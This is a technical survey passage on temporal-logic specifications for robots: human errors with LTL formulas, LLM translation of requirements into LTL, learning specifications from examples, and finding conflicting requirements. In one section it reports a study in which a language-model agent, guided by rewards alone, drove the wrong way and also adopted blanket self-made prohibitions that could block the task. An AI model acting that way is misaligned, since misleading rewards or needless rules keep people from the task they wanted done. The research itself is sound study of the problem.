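Writing was the hardest of these tasks for every group. The symposium results look poor for specialists, but the groups did not all answer the same questions, and those who took part during the session had 15 minutes.

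People also made errors involving finite traces. One question asked them to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) in LTLf. Seven answers described a light that goes off and comes on again, but didn't account for every red step requiring another red step two steps later. Because a finite trace ends, it can satisfy the formula only if it has no red steps. Six people made the reverse error of trying to write "green is on in the final state" in standard LTL, whose traces have no final state.

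Novices also tended to treat X as covering a stretch of time. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", 11 answers from the US class were G ¬XXX red. This formula forbids red from step 3 onward but permits it at steps 0, 1 and 2, which are three states in a row.

### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if it permits a trace that its author wants to forbid, and too strong if it forbids a trace that its author wants to permit. Some specifications are both, such as G ¬XXX red. Another is G(alarm → dock), which also permits a robot to be at the dock when the alarm sounds and leave at the next step.

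Suppose someone writes the delivery robot's rules and forgets both "always" operators, which leaves ¬wet ∧ ¬staff ∧ F office. The two prohibitions now apply only at step 0, when the robot is at its dock. Either forbidden route satisfies the formula, and planning software will return one without warning. If the writer instead forgets "eventually", the formula is G ¬wet ∧ G ¬staff ∧ office. This requires the robot to be in the office at step 0, when it is still at its dock, so no route can satisfy the formula, even if the wet corridor is dried.

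Errors that make a formula too strong can therefore produce an over-constrained specification even where the task itself contains no conflict. They differ in how easily software can find them:

- A student asked for a blue light that alternates, starting with on, might write G(blue ∧ X ¬blue). This requires blue to be both on and off at step 1, so no trace satisfies it, and a standard check reports this whatever the environment.
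- One question asked for a green light that may be on at first but must end up off for good. Two answers were G green U G ¬green. The left-hand side would require green for ever, so the formula holds only if the light is never on. It passes the standard check, because a dark panel satisfies it.
- dock U loaded passes the same check and fails only where a parcel might never come.

Greenman and colleagues' counts suggest that when people write a wrong formula, it is more often too weak than too strong, although the study did not sort errors by direction. Of the 206 labels they attached to wrong formulas, 106 were Implicit G or Other Implicit. Implicit G in this task usually meant a missing "always", which weakens a formula in most positions. Other Implicit covers only formulas that demand too little. Implicit F, which usually makes a formula too strong, accounts for 13 labels.

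Answers to Prasad and colleagues' online tutor follow a similar pattern. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly, and the most common misconceptions were Implicit G and Other Implicit. The tutor mixes trace questions with multiple-choice translation and builds its wrong options from the catalogue of known misconceptions, so these figures can't reveal errors missing from the catalogue.

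### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

Someone who approves a robot's specification has to consider every behaviour it permits, which is harder than checking one trace. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on this task. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose formulas can include numerical measurements and time limits. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose (too weak), or no plan could meet it (too strong).

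Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong well over half the time about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

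Participants saw formulas, decision trees, or English text with every symbol spelled out. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Most participants had no such background, and the logic was not LTL, so the 45% is weak evidence of how a verification engineer would do. Other evidence also supports the lean towards "valid". Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people had more trouble with traces that violate the formula than with traces that satisfy it. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) then tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method.

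These results count against the common claim that LTL formulas are "typically easy to interpret by human users", as Raha and colleagues write in their work on inferring formulas from example traces. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that call temporal-logic specifications interpretable or make similar claims, and found none that had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

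An error that makes a specification too strong is also more likely to be noticed than one that makes it too weak, because the planning software fails when no plan can meet the specification, and somebody has to investigate. The software still produces a plan when the specification is too weak, and reviewers tend to approve the specification.

### What software can check

There is a case for LTL even if people read it poorly. The English instruction about the dock does not show that it has three readings. Writing each reading as a formula makes the three explicit, and software can then find a trace that separates any two of them by satisfying one but not the other. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this in LTLf. It first tries all short traces. If none separates the formulas, it can translate each formula into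 an automaton and combine the two into one that accepts exactly the traces on which the formulas disagree. It then returns one of those traces or reports that none exists. The single-step trace {dock} separates the first two dock formulas.

A check of this kind would help specialists too. Greenman and colleagues describe (G red) U ¬red, a common wrong answer, as unsatisfiable. But an "until" formula is true whenever its right-hand side is already true, so any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it. Prasad and colleagues say that learners wrongly expect F x to mean (¬x) U x, but the two are equivalent, because if x ever happens, there is a first time it happens.

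Software can also help people check whether a formula means what they intended. *STL Debugger* is a tool in which a user writes an STL formula, sees examples of its meaning and revises it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool was useful for writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations, even to people with backgrounds in logic. Such tools are limited, as Greenman and colleagues point out, because checking a formula against a model of the system does not reveal the error if both are wrong in the same way.

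Prasad, Austen and colleagues avoid showing users the formula, because they expect that people asked to confirm one will often agree out of laziness or too much trust in the software. Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas, shows the user traces on which the candidates disagree, and eliminates candidates that conflict with the user's verdicts. If it eliminates them all, it reports that none fits. The researchers also want to ask few questions, because tired users make mistakes.

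In a test with people who knew almost no LTL, the candidates were answers from participants in the earlier studies. The median user judged 8 traces with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. Two error-free verdicts would be enough to reduce three candidates to one, so PICK requires more than the minimum, but the number of verdicts grows slowly as candidates are added.

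## Can a specification be obtained from plain language or examples?

PICK needs candidate formulas, which software can produce from a requirement in ordinary language or from examples of good and bad behaviour. Language models translate short, regular sentences well, but they make more mistakes as the formula becomes more complex. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got almost a third of the requirements wrong.

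### From a sentence to a formula

Most translation systems go through some or all of four stages. Suppose someone tells the delivery robot, "Get to the office, but keep out of the wet corridor and the staff rooms." The system has to identify the propositions by matching "the office" to *office* and "the wet corridor" to *wet*. If it has no list of propositions, it has to invent them.

A language model then drafts the formula, often in an intermediate form. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Req2LTL, in which the model breaks a requirement into a tree of conditions, time expressions and basic statements, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to write stylised English such as "always, if p, then eventually q", which a parser converts to LTL. Both systems convert by fixed rules,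 so a formula with the wrong meaning points to a mistake by the model.

A parser then tests whether the formula is grammatical, and a solver tests whether any trace satisfies it. NeuroNL2LTL also rejects formulas that every trace satisfies, since they require nothing. If a formula fails, the system tries to repair it or has the model try again. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses small models on local computers, checks a whole set of requirements together and shows the user which ones conflict. These checks don't use a map, so the delivery robot's three rules pass them even though no route on its floor satisfies all three.

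Finally, the user confirms the result. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules turn the formula back into English, and the user has to approve that text before the software designs a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based text, which is designed to follow the formula exactly. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way. The step may catch fewer than hoped, since people tend to approve faulty specifications.

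### Why the scores range from 28% to 97%

Published success rates vary widely. At the high end, Req2LTL scored about 95% on sentences from academic benchmarks. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models five attempts at each of 15 requirements from real software documents, and graded all 450 formulas by hand. The table compares these results with the others.

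| Evaluation | Requirements | Propositions | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, academic | short sentences about circuits, navigation and email | placeholders supplied | identical string | 94.5–96.7%, Req2LTL with GPT-4o |
| Ma and colleagues, industrial | 112 from two spacecraft systems | model identifies them | two experts must agree | 88%, Req2LTL with GPT-4o |
| Quansah and Bonnah | thirteen technical domains | supplied with definitions | logical equivalence | 28%, their own model |
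| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from software documents | model identifies them | grading by hand | 63% (GPT 5-mini) to 83% (GPT 5.2) at the first attempt |
| Andresel and colleagues | 36 hard cases | named in the sentence | match with one expert's reading | 50% or 75%, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract | 5,900 sentences for 1,475 formulas | placeholders supplied | logical equivalence | 69%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
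| Bayat and colleagues, robot | moves between coloured regions | model matches phrases to regions | logical equivalence | 48%, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The highest scores come from string matching, the strictest scoring method. It rejects ¬F wet when the reference is G ¬wet, although the two formulas mean the same, while a test of logical equivalence accepts both. The sentences used for those scores must therefore have been easy. On average they were about a third as long as the spacecraft requirements, and only 10% had two or more layers of nesting, compared with 63% of the requirements.

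On the spacecraft requirements, GPT-4o with a plain prompt found 98.5% of the propositions but produced a correct formula only 44% of the time, because it often put the propositions together wrongly. Having it build the tree step by step raised its score to 88%.

Bayat and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure the effect of complexity. They generated random formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions, translated them into English using fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. All five models they tested did worse as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. Sentence length made little difference after allowing for formula size and nesting. Random formulas may not resemble the requirements that people write, so the trend is more informative than the average score.

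Models can also do worse when they have to work out the propositions themselves. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 48% when it had to connect phrases in the instructions with regions on a map, and Quansah and Bonnah's model's score fell from 28% to 19% when it wasn't given the propositions' definitions. The models in Newcomb and Ochoa's test chose their own propositions and still did fairly well, perhaps because a human grader can accept any sensible choice. The test had only 15 requirements, each worth almost seven percentage points, so GPT 5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview (83% to 81%) means little.

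Some of the errors are disagreements about what a sentence means. One of the hard cases for LTLGuard is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The condition could mean that at least one of a and b is false, or that both are. The benchmark accepts only the first reading. When Andresel and colleagues accepted other plausible readings, LTLGuard's score rose from 50% to 64%.

LTLGuard's 75% in the table is partly due to stored examples that resemble the test cases. LTLGuard looks up similar sentences with known translations and shows them to the model, and its collection included examples with the same structure as 15 of the 36 test cases. Without them, the score fell to 50%. In the example above, changing the stored translation also changed the model's answer. This dependence on stored examples makes the test less meaningful, but it could help a company that wants all its requirements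 read according to its own conventions.

The test material can be faulty as well. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and ended up rewriting 29% of the paraphrases in the benchmark. This raised the average score by about ten percentage points. (The review could only raise scores, because every model had failed on the sentences it covered.)

Reference formulas can be doubtful too. One spacecraft requirement is that while navigation uses two modules, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of the modules' angles, unless the system switches to one module or GPS returns. Ma and colleagues translate this as G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))), and count GPT-4o's version, G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average), as wrong. But the "until" (U) in their formula requires that the system eventually switches or GPS returns. A spacecraft that never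 regains GPS, uses both modules forever and always averages their angles correctly seems to meet the requirement, but it violates their formula and satisfies GPT-4o's.

The scores are also too old to show how well the best current models perform. Quansah and Bonnah tested three general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored between 13% and 15% when given five examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released successors, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to all the models in these tests.

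### Formulas that pass every check and are still wrong

In Quansah and Bonnah's test, 86.2% of the model's formulas were grammatical, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. About two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were therefore wrong by that standard. The checks were still useful in training, where the model earned a reward for every formula that passed, even if it wasn't equivalent to the reference. Without this stage, only 18% of its formulas were equivalent.

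Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the errors that the checks had missed. In 41%, the model grouped the parts of the formula wrongly, for instance writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Both formulas are satisfiable, but the trace {p}, {q}, { }, { }, … satisfies only p U (q → r). In another 28%, the model confused "until" with a related operator such as "weak until", a mistake people also make.

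Some errors are hard to spot even for someone who reads the formula. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test allows a manual override except under two named conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula that permits the override at the next step when neither condition holds. But it does not limit the override when one of the conditions holds, which is the only case the requirement restricts. Across all six models, 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

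The models also did badly on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the caller and left out the listeners, or the reverse. These omissions make a specification too weak, and planning software does not reveal such errors.

A mistranslation can also hide a conflict or misidentify its cause. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three requirements that cannot all hold: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. LTLGuard correctly reported a conflict, but its explanation was wrong because it had translated "no request shall be granted" as "there are never any requests", which contradicts the third requirement on its own. When the second requirement was worded as "requests are never granted", one version of the system joined the three formulas with "or" instead of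 "and", which removes the conflict. It therefore makes sense to check the translation before dropping a requirement because of a reported conflict.

Once the formula is right, the remaining steps are much more reliable. In the robot test, Bayat and colleagues found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that their software could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula. They had already discarded formulas that conflicted with the map, such as one requiring the robot to be in two separate regions at once.

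### Learning from accepted and rejected traces

Someone who cannot write a formula may still be able to say whether a particular run was acceptable. The learning problem is then to find a formula that is true of every trace the person accepts and false of every trace they reject.

Suppose a user accepts the delivery robot's staff-room route, { }, { }, {staff}, {staff}, {office}, and rejects the wet route, { }, { }, {wet}, {office}. G ¬wet, F staff ("visit a staff room at some point") and XXX staff ("be in a staff room at step 3") all fit both labels. Learning software usually returns the smallest formula that fits, but G ¬wet and F staff are equally small if a negated proposition counts as one symbol. As with PICK, it helps to ask the user about traces on which the candidates disagree. The single-step trace { }, in which the robot stays at the dock, satisfies G ¬wet but not F staff. Accepting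 it rules out F staff, and rejecting it rules out G ¬wet.

In general, an accepted trace can rule out formulas that are too strong, and a rejected trace can rule out formulas that are too weak. A learner that sees only one kind of trace therefore cannot guard against both errors.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* turns this idea into a complete procedure for LTLf. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, which can mean generating more than five million formulas. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, compares it with another candidate, and asks the user to label a trace that satisfies only one of them. The label eliminates one of the two, along with every other candidate that is inconsistent with it. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate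 without asking. It stops when only the hypothesis is left. If the intended formula is among the candidates and all the answers are correct, the result is guaranteed to be equivalent to it.

In one example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a later delivery and make no other pickup in between. At one stage, the learner's hypothesis required only that a delivery follow each pickup. The learner queried the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which was rejected, ruling out that hypothesis.

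The learner found all 36 formulas in the tests. It needed 16.2 labels on average when traces could be any sequence, and 12.5 when they had to be possible in a particular environment. Most of these labels came from an initial random sample of ten traces. The formulas had at most seven symbols, and the learner was given each formula's size to within one symbol. In a trial run, allowing one more symbol for the largest formulas produced 31 million candidates and used 3.4 GB of memory. The user was a program that never made a mistake, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with people.

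The learner can also use hints, which are answers to questions such as "Is something required missing?" Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm when the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, but they reduced its success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74% when it used them to exclude candidates.

Testing a learned formula on ordinary behaviour may not reveal that it is wrong. Another version of the learner, which compared only three competing formulas in each round, used fewer labels but often stopped too early. When traces could be any sequence, 60 random tests exposed all 44 of its wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, they exposed only 3 of 135, because random actions rarely produced a run on which the wrong formula and the right one gave different results.

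Examples cannot distinguish two specifications that are true of exactly the same runs in an environment. In a simulated taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are two such specifications, since a taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. On the delivery robot's floor, every dry route to the office goes through the staff rooms, so no possible run distinguishes F office ∧ G ¬wet from F office ∧ G ¬wet ∧ F staff. A learner could choose the longer formula without anyone noticing. If a dry shortcut later opened, that formula would still require the robot to go through a staff room, and if the staff rooms then closed, it would make the delivery impossible.

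### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations supply only accepted traces. A formula that allows only those traces fits the demonstrations, but so does one that allows every trace, so the learner has to choose how far to generalise.

Watanabe and colleagues learn an automaton instead of a formula. Their software first builds a tree containing exactly the demonstrated traces, then merges states that appear to play the same role. Each merge can allow traces that nobody demonstrated. The automaton also records how often the demonstrator chose each option, and a planner can use these frequencies as preferences.

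One test used a small grid where a robot has to reach a charging station. The robot must avoid lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off on a carpet before it charges. With cautious merging, the software learned from five demonstrations that the robot must visit the carpet after getting wet, and also that it must reach the charging station exactly one step after leaving the carpet. Nobody intended the second rule, but every demonstration that included the carpet happened to follow it. On a map with an empty cell between the carpet and the charging station, a wet robot could not obey that rule.

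An earlier method learned from the same five demonstrations without producing this rule, because its language had no "next" operator with which to express it. The choice of language therefore limits which accidental patterns can become requirements. More varied demonstrations would also help, since a single demonstration in which the robot takes two steps to reach the charger would refute the rule.

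With much more aggressive merging, the software made the opposite mistake. The automaton required only that the robot reach the charging station and dropped the safety rules. To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues have the designer supply the safety rules as an LTL formula. The software then merges two states only if they correspond to the same state of the safety automaton. As long as the demonstrations are safe, the learned automaton cannot accept an unsafe trace, however aggressive the merging. Learning first and removing unsafe traces afterwards is equally safe, but in the test it gave a larger automaton and distorted the preferences. Either way, the designer has to know the safety rules in advance, and the software can still learn unnecessary requirements.

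### Learning from danger warnings

An agent may also have to work out safety rules from its own mistakes. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a language model can do this when all it learns about safety is which of its steps were dangerous. The model plans a series of moves, then receives a reward and any danger warnings. After a few attempts, it writes a short list of rules in English to guide its next attempts. Someone would have to translate these rules into LTL before a shield could enforce them.

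Gallego used five small grid worlds, with three rounds of three attempts, and ran each experiment three times. By the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically received no warnings in any world. Gemini 3 Flash also reached a median of zero, but its results varied more. Both models now have successors. The warnings were essential in some of the worlds. In a race where the reward could be misleading, Claude started with the safe strategy, but reflecting on rewards alone usually led it to drive the wrong way.

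Some of the rules are quite precise. In a world where the agent can push a box into a corner and not get it out again, Claude wrote that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and entering from the west is safe. This is correct for that grid but could be wrong for one with walls in different places. Other rules are blanket prohibitions. In one world, picking up a certain item makes most of the agent's later moves random, and Claude treated the item's cell as a wall. This does little harm when there is another route, but it would make the task impossible if the cell lay on the only path to the goal.

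False warnings can make rules stricter still. Gallego added them at random to harmless steps. When half of the harmless steps triggered a warning, performance fell by 15% on average, and by 59% in the most sensitive world. In the race, the agent did worst when only 5% of harmless steps did so. Gallego suggests that this rate was high enough to make the agent overreact to single warnings but too low to make it doubt them. At higher rates, the agent counted an action as dangerous only if the warning appeared in at least two attempts. The dip at 5% occurred in only one world, so it may be due to chance. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be more harmful.

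A warning shows which step was dangerous but not why. Suppose the delivery robot enters staff room A twice, each time during a meeting, and gets a warning both times. The warnings fit both "never enter a staff room" and "never enter a staff room during a meeting". If the robot adopts the broader rule, it stops entering staff rooms, so it never makes the warning-free visit that would show the rule is too strict. The broader rule and the ban on the wet corridor together leave the robot with no route to the office.

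## When does a specification leave no safe trace, and how is the cause found?

A specification can fail because it contradicts itself. A consistent specification can also fail if the environment rules out every trace that satisfies it, if something outside the agent's control can prevent success, or if the best available policy succeeds too rarely. For example, the delivery robot's three rules are consistent, but no route on its floor satisfies them all.

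### Four kinds of failure

A specification is unsatisfiable if no trace in any environment satisfies it. G ¬wet ∧ F wet is an example. Software can test for this without a map by translating the formula into an automaton and searching for an accepting run.

A satisfiable specification is infeasible if the agent cannot produce any trace that satisfies it, as with the delivery robot's three rules. Testing for infeasibility does need a map, because the test searches the product of the environment and the automaton.

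Suppose the building manager drops the rule about staff rooms, but the staff can lock the door between rooms A and B. The remaining specification, G ¬wet ∧ F office, is feasible, since the robot can get through if the door is open. However, it is unrealizable, because the staff could keep the door locked forever and the robot has no strategy to prevent that. Software tests for this by solving a game against the environment, as it does when building a shield, but with the goal included.

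Now suppose there is no lock, but the hall floor is slippery. Each time the robot tries to enter room A, it slides into the wet cell with probability 0.1, so the best policy satisfies G ¬wet ∧ F office with probability 0.9. If the manager requires 0.95, no policy is good enough. Software tests for this by computing the highest satisfaction probability on the product and comparing it with the requirement.

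| Failure | Example | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | G ¬wet ∧ F wet | any trace that satisfies the formula |
| Infeasible | the three delivery rules | a satisfying trace in the product |
| Unrealizable | a door that staff can keep locked | a strategy that wins against every environment |
| Probability too low | a 10% risk of sliding, with 95% success required | a policy that succeeds often enough |

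The game and the probability calculation can give different results for the same floor. In the game, an opponent who controls the slips could make the robot slide every time, so the specification is also unrealizable on the slippery floor. But a manager who requires a probability of only 0.85 doesn't need to change anything. If a slip merely left the robot in the hall, it could keep trying and would reach the office with probability 1, but the specification would still be unrealizable.

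Robotics papers often divide these cases differently. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, encode the map as additional formulas in the specification, so their term "unsatisfiable" also covers specifications called infeasible here. They use "unsynthesizable" for any specification that is unsatisfiable or unrealizable.

The same task on the same floor can be feasible for one robot and infeasible for another. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) gives an example in which a robot has to visit three areas in order and then return to where it started without re-entering the first. A fast robot follows its planned path only roughly, so the planning software shrinks the areas the robot must reach and enlarges the area it must avoid. When the robot is allowed high accelerations, the enlarged area blocks the way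 back. The user's map still shows a gap there, so the failure is hard to understand without an explanation.

### Proving that the delivery is impossible

To prove the delivery robot's specification infeasible, software starts with the pair (dock, not yet) and repeatedly adds every pair the robot can reach in one more move, until no new pairs appear.

| Moves from the start | New pairs |
|---|---|
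| 0 | (dock, not yet) |
| 1 | (hall, not yet) |
| 2 | (wet cell, broken), (staff room A, broken) |
| 3 | (hall, broken), (staff room B, broken), (office, broken) |
| 4 | (dock, broken) |
| 5 | none |

Since a fifth move reaches no new pairs, every longer trace stays among these eight. None of the pairs contains "done", the only accepting state, so no trace satisfies the specification. This short search covers infinitely many traces and every possible policy, including those with memory.

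Some formulas need a further check. To satisfy G F office, for example, the robot must visit the office infinitely often, so the search must find an accepting pair that the robot can reach and then return to.

The proof depends on the map being accurate. If the map omits a dry passage from the hall to the office, the search will still report that the delivery is impossible. A robot without a map cannot run the search.

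### No safe trace, or no safe route to the goal

Raman and Kress-Gazit use the term livelock for a case where the robot can obey its safety rules indefinitely but cannot reach one of its goals without breaking them. The delivery robot, which can always wait at its dock, is in a livelock. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a state where every possible move breaks a safety rule. The delivery robot would face a deadlock if another rule required it to be out of both the dock and the hall at step 2.

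The simplest way to tell a deadlock from a livelock is to remove the goals and repeat the test. If the safety rules pass on their own, the problem is a livelock. If they fail, the problem is a deadlock, meaning that no trace is safe or, in a game, that the start is outside the winning region. The difference matters because a robot in a livelock, unlike one heading for a deadlock, can wait safely while somebody corrects the specification.

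### Requirements that only look contradictory

These cases are easy to misjudge by reading the formulas. Kim and colleagues describe a robot arm that moves two objects among three locations, one object at a time. Let *a* mean that object 1 is in location 3, and *b* that object 2 is there. One requirement, F(a ∧ F b), is meant to put object 2 in location 3 after object 1, so that object 2 can end up on top. The other, G(¬a U b), is meant to keep object 1 out of location 3 until object 2 has moved there.

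The requirements are compatible, although each object seems to have to wait for the other. "Eventually" and "until" both include the present, so a trace in which *a* and *b* first become true at the same step, and then stay true, satisfies both formulas.

The formulas as written do not support Kim and colleagues' claim that the arm cannot satisfy both requirements because it cannot move both objects at once. The arm can put object 2 in location 3, leave it there, and bring object 1 afterwards. Object 1 is elsewhere until object 2 arrives, and *b* is true from then on, so the second formula holds. The first holds as soon as both objects are in location 3, so the arm satisfies the specification even though it has stacked the objects in the wrong order.

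The formulas describe where the objects are, but the requirements are about when the arm puts them there. Suppose *a* and *b* are instead true only at the steps when the objects arrive in location 3. The first formula then requires object 1 to arrive at some step, and the second allows this only if object 2 arrives at the same step. A trace in which both objects repeatedly arrive together satisfies both formulas, so the formulas are still consistent. But they are now infeasible for an arm that moves one object at a time, as Kim and colleagues intended.

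### Finding a core by dropping requirements

Knowing that a long specification has failed is little help to the person fixing it. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore look for a minimal core, which is a set of requirements that fails on its own but succeeds if any one requirement is removed. Their most general method removes one requirement at a time and repeats the test. If the remaining requirements still fail, the method leaves that requirement out. Otherwise, it puts it back.

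Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth requirement, G camera, which says that its camera must always be on.

| Requirement removed | Requirements tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| G camera | G ¬wet, G ¬staff, F office | infeasible | leave out |
| G ¬wet | G ¬staff, F office | feasible | put back |
| G ¬staff | G ¬wet, F office | feasible | put back |
| F office | G ¬wet, G ¬staff | feasible | put back |

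The core is the three original rules. Finding it took four tests, one for each requirement, in addition to the test that revealed the failure. With 20 requirements, this method needs 20 tests, while testing every subset would take more than a million.

One pass is enough because removing requirements never makes a specification harder to satisfy. If removing G ¬wet made a larger set feasible, removing it from the smaller set left at the end also makes that set feasible. The same reasoning applies when the test is whether the best satisfaction probability is at least 0.95, since removing a requirement cannot lower that probability.

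Raman and Kress-Gazit reduce the number of tests further by first identifying one goal that the robot cannot reach. They then keep that goal fixed and remove only safety rules. Each test can still be slow. For the class of formulas they use, the bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible states. Each extra proposition doubles the number of states, which multiplies the bound by eight.

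They also describe a method that is often faster. It writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps as a logical formula without temporal operators, and gives this to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be true. If the formula cannot be true, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting parts, which the software traces back to the user's sentences. Most solver calls took less than a millisecond, although in one example each took about a minute.

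For a livelock, the core depends on the number of steps. The map alone makes it impossible for the delivery robot to be in the office at step 2, so the core contains neither prohibition. At step 3, only the wet route would be quick enough, so the core contains G ¬wet but not G ¬staff. From step 4 on, it contains both. A user who saw only the core for step 3 would not learn that opening the staff rooms would also solve the problem. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest sufficient number of steps, and mostly used 15 in their examples.

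### More than one core

A specification can have several cores, and the order in which the software tries removing requirements determines which one it finds. Suppose a night rule says that the delivery robot must never leave its dock. This rule and F office form one core, and the original three rules form another. If the software tries removing the night rule first, the original three still conflict, so it discards the night rule and returns those three. If it tries removing the two prohibitions first, it discards both and returns the night rule and F office.

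A user who sees only the core of two might cancel the night rule and expect the robot to set out, but the other conflict would remain. The core of three is minimal because removing any one of its requirements resolves its conflict, even though the core of two is smaller.

*Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that lists all the cores of an unsatisfiable LTLf specification. There can be exponentially many, but the program can report each one as it finds it. On standard benchmarks, it competed well with programs that return only one core.

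The program searches for conflicts among traces up to a certain length, which can produce false cores at first. For example, if one requirement requires *b* to be true at step 5 and another requires it to be false at that step, no three-step trace satisfies either, so each looks like a core by itself. The program checks every candidate core without the length limit, discards those that are satisfiable, and repeats the search with longer traces.

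A core shows that requirements conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Removing any one of the delivery robot's three rules makes the rest feasible, and the core does not indicate whether the manager cares most about dry wheels, private staff rooms or the parcel. The mistake may also be outside the core. Raman and Kress-Gazit treat the assumptions about the environment as correct, so a core cannot reveal a missing assumption.

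### Counterstrategies

Some traces still satisfy an unrealizable specification, so a list of conflicting requirements may not convince the user that anything is wrong. A counterstrategy provides evidence of the problem. It is a strategy for the environment that makes the specification fail whatever the agent does, without breaking any assumption about the environment.

The simplest counterstrategies are fixed sequences of events. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for such sequences when software cannot build a shield. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, and the shield responds with a whole number y. If x is less than 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be less than x at the same step.

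The environment can win by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no whole number is. If fractions were allowed, 1.5 would work. The software finds this sequence by checking whether there are values of x for which every choice of y breaks a rule. It finds none for one step, then tries two steps and finds this sequence. Finding such a sequence proves that the shield is impossible, but an unsuccessful search rules out only fixed sequences up to the length it tried.

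Sometimes no fixed sequence is enough, because the environment has to react to what the agent does. In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a fire-fighting robot that starts on the deck of a house and must keep visiting the porch. It can get there through the kitchen, which is next to the deck, or through the bedroom and then the living room. It must not enter the kitchen while it senses a person, or the living room while it senses a fire. The environment is not allowed to produce both signals at once.

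The environment's counterstrategy is to signal a person whenever the robot is on the deck and a fire whenever it is in the bedroom. The robot can then move between these two rooms but never leave them. A fixed sequence of signals would not trap the robot, so the environment has to choose each signal according to the robot's position. If the first two signals in a fixed sequence were both "person", the robot could go to the bedroom and then the living room. If either were anything else, it could wait on the deck and enter the kitchen at that step.

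### The game of hide-and-seek

Raman and Kress-Gazit's main example is a robot that plays hide-and-seek. The robot counts while the other player hides, then starts seeking when it hears a whistle. It hides when it finds the other player and goes back to counting when the other player finds it. Under the specification, the robot must never have two of these roles at once, and no two of its three sensor signals can occur together. While seeking, the robot must visit every room.

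These rules sound reasonable, but the specification is unrealizable. The counterstrategy needs only one unexpected signal:

| Step | Signal from the environment | What the rules require of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | count, as the game begins |
| 1 | "found the other player" | keep counting, because there was no whistle at step 0 |
| 2 | any | hide, because it found the player at step 1, and keep counting, because there was no whistle |

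The robot deadlocks at step 2 because it would have to hide and count at once, which the specification forbids. Whoever wrote the rules presumably assumed that a robot does not find anyone while it is counting, but the specification does not include that assumption. The specification is still satisfiable, because the robot can play correctly if the signals arrive only when they make sense.

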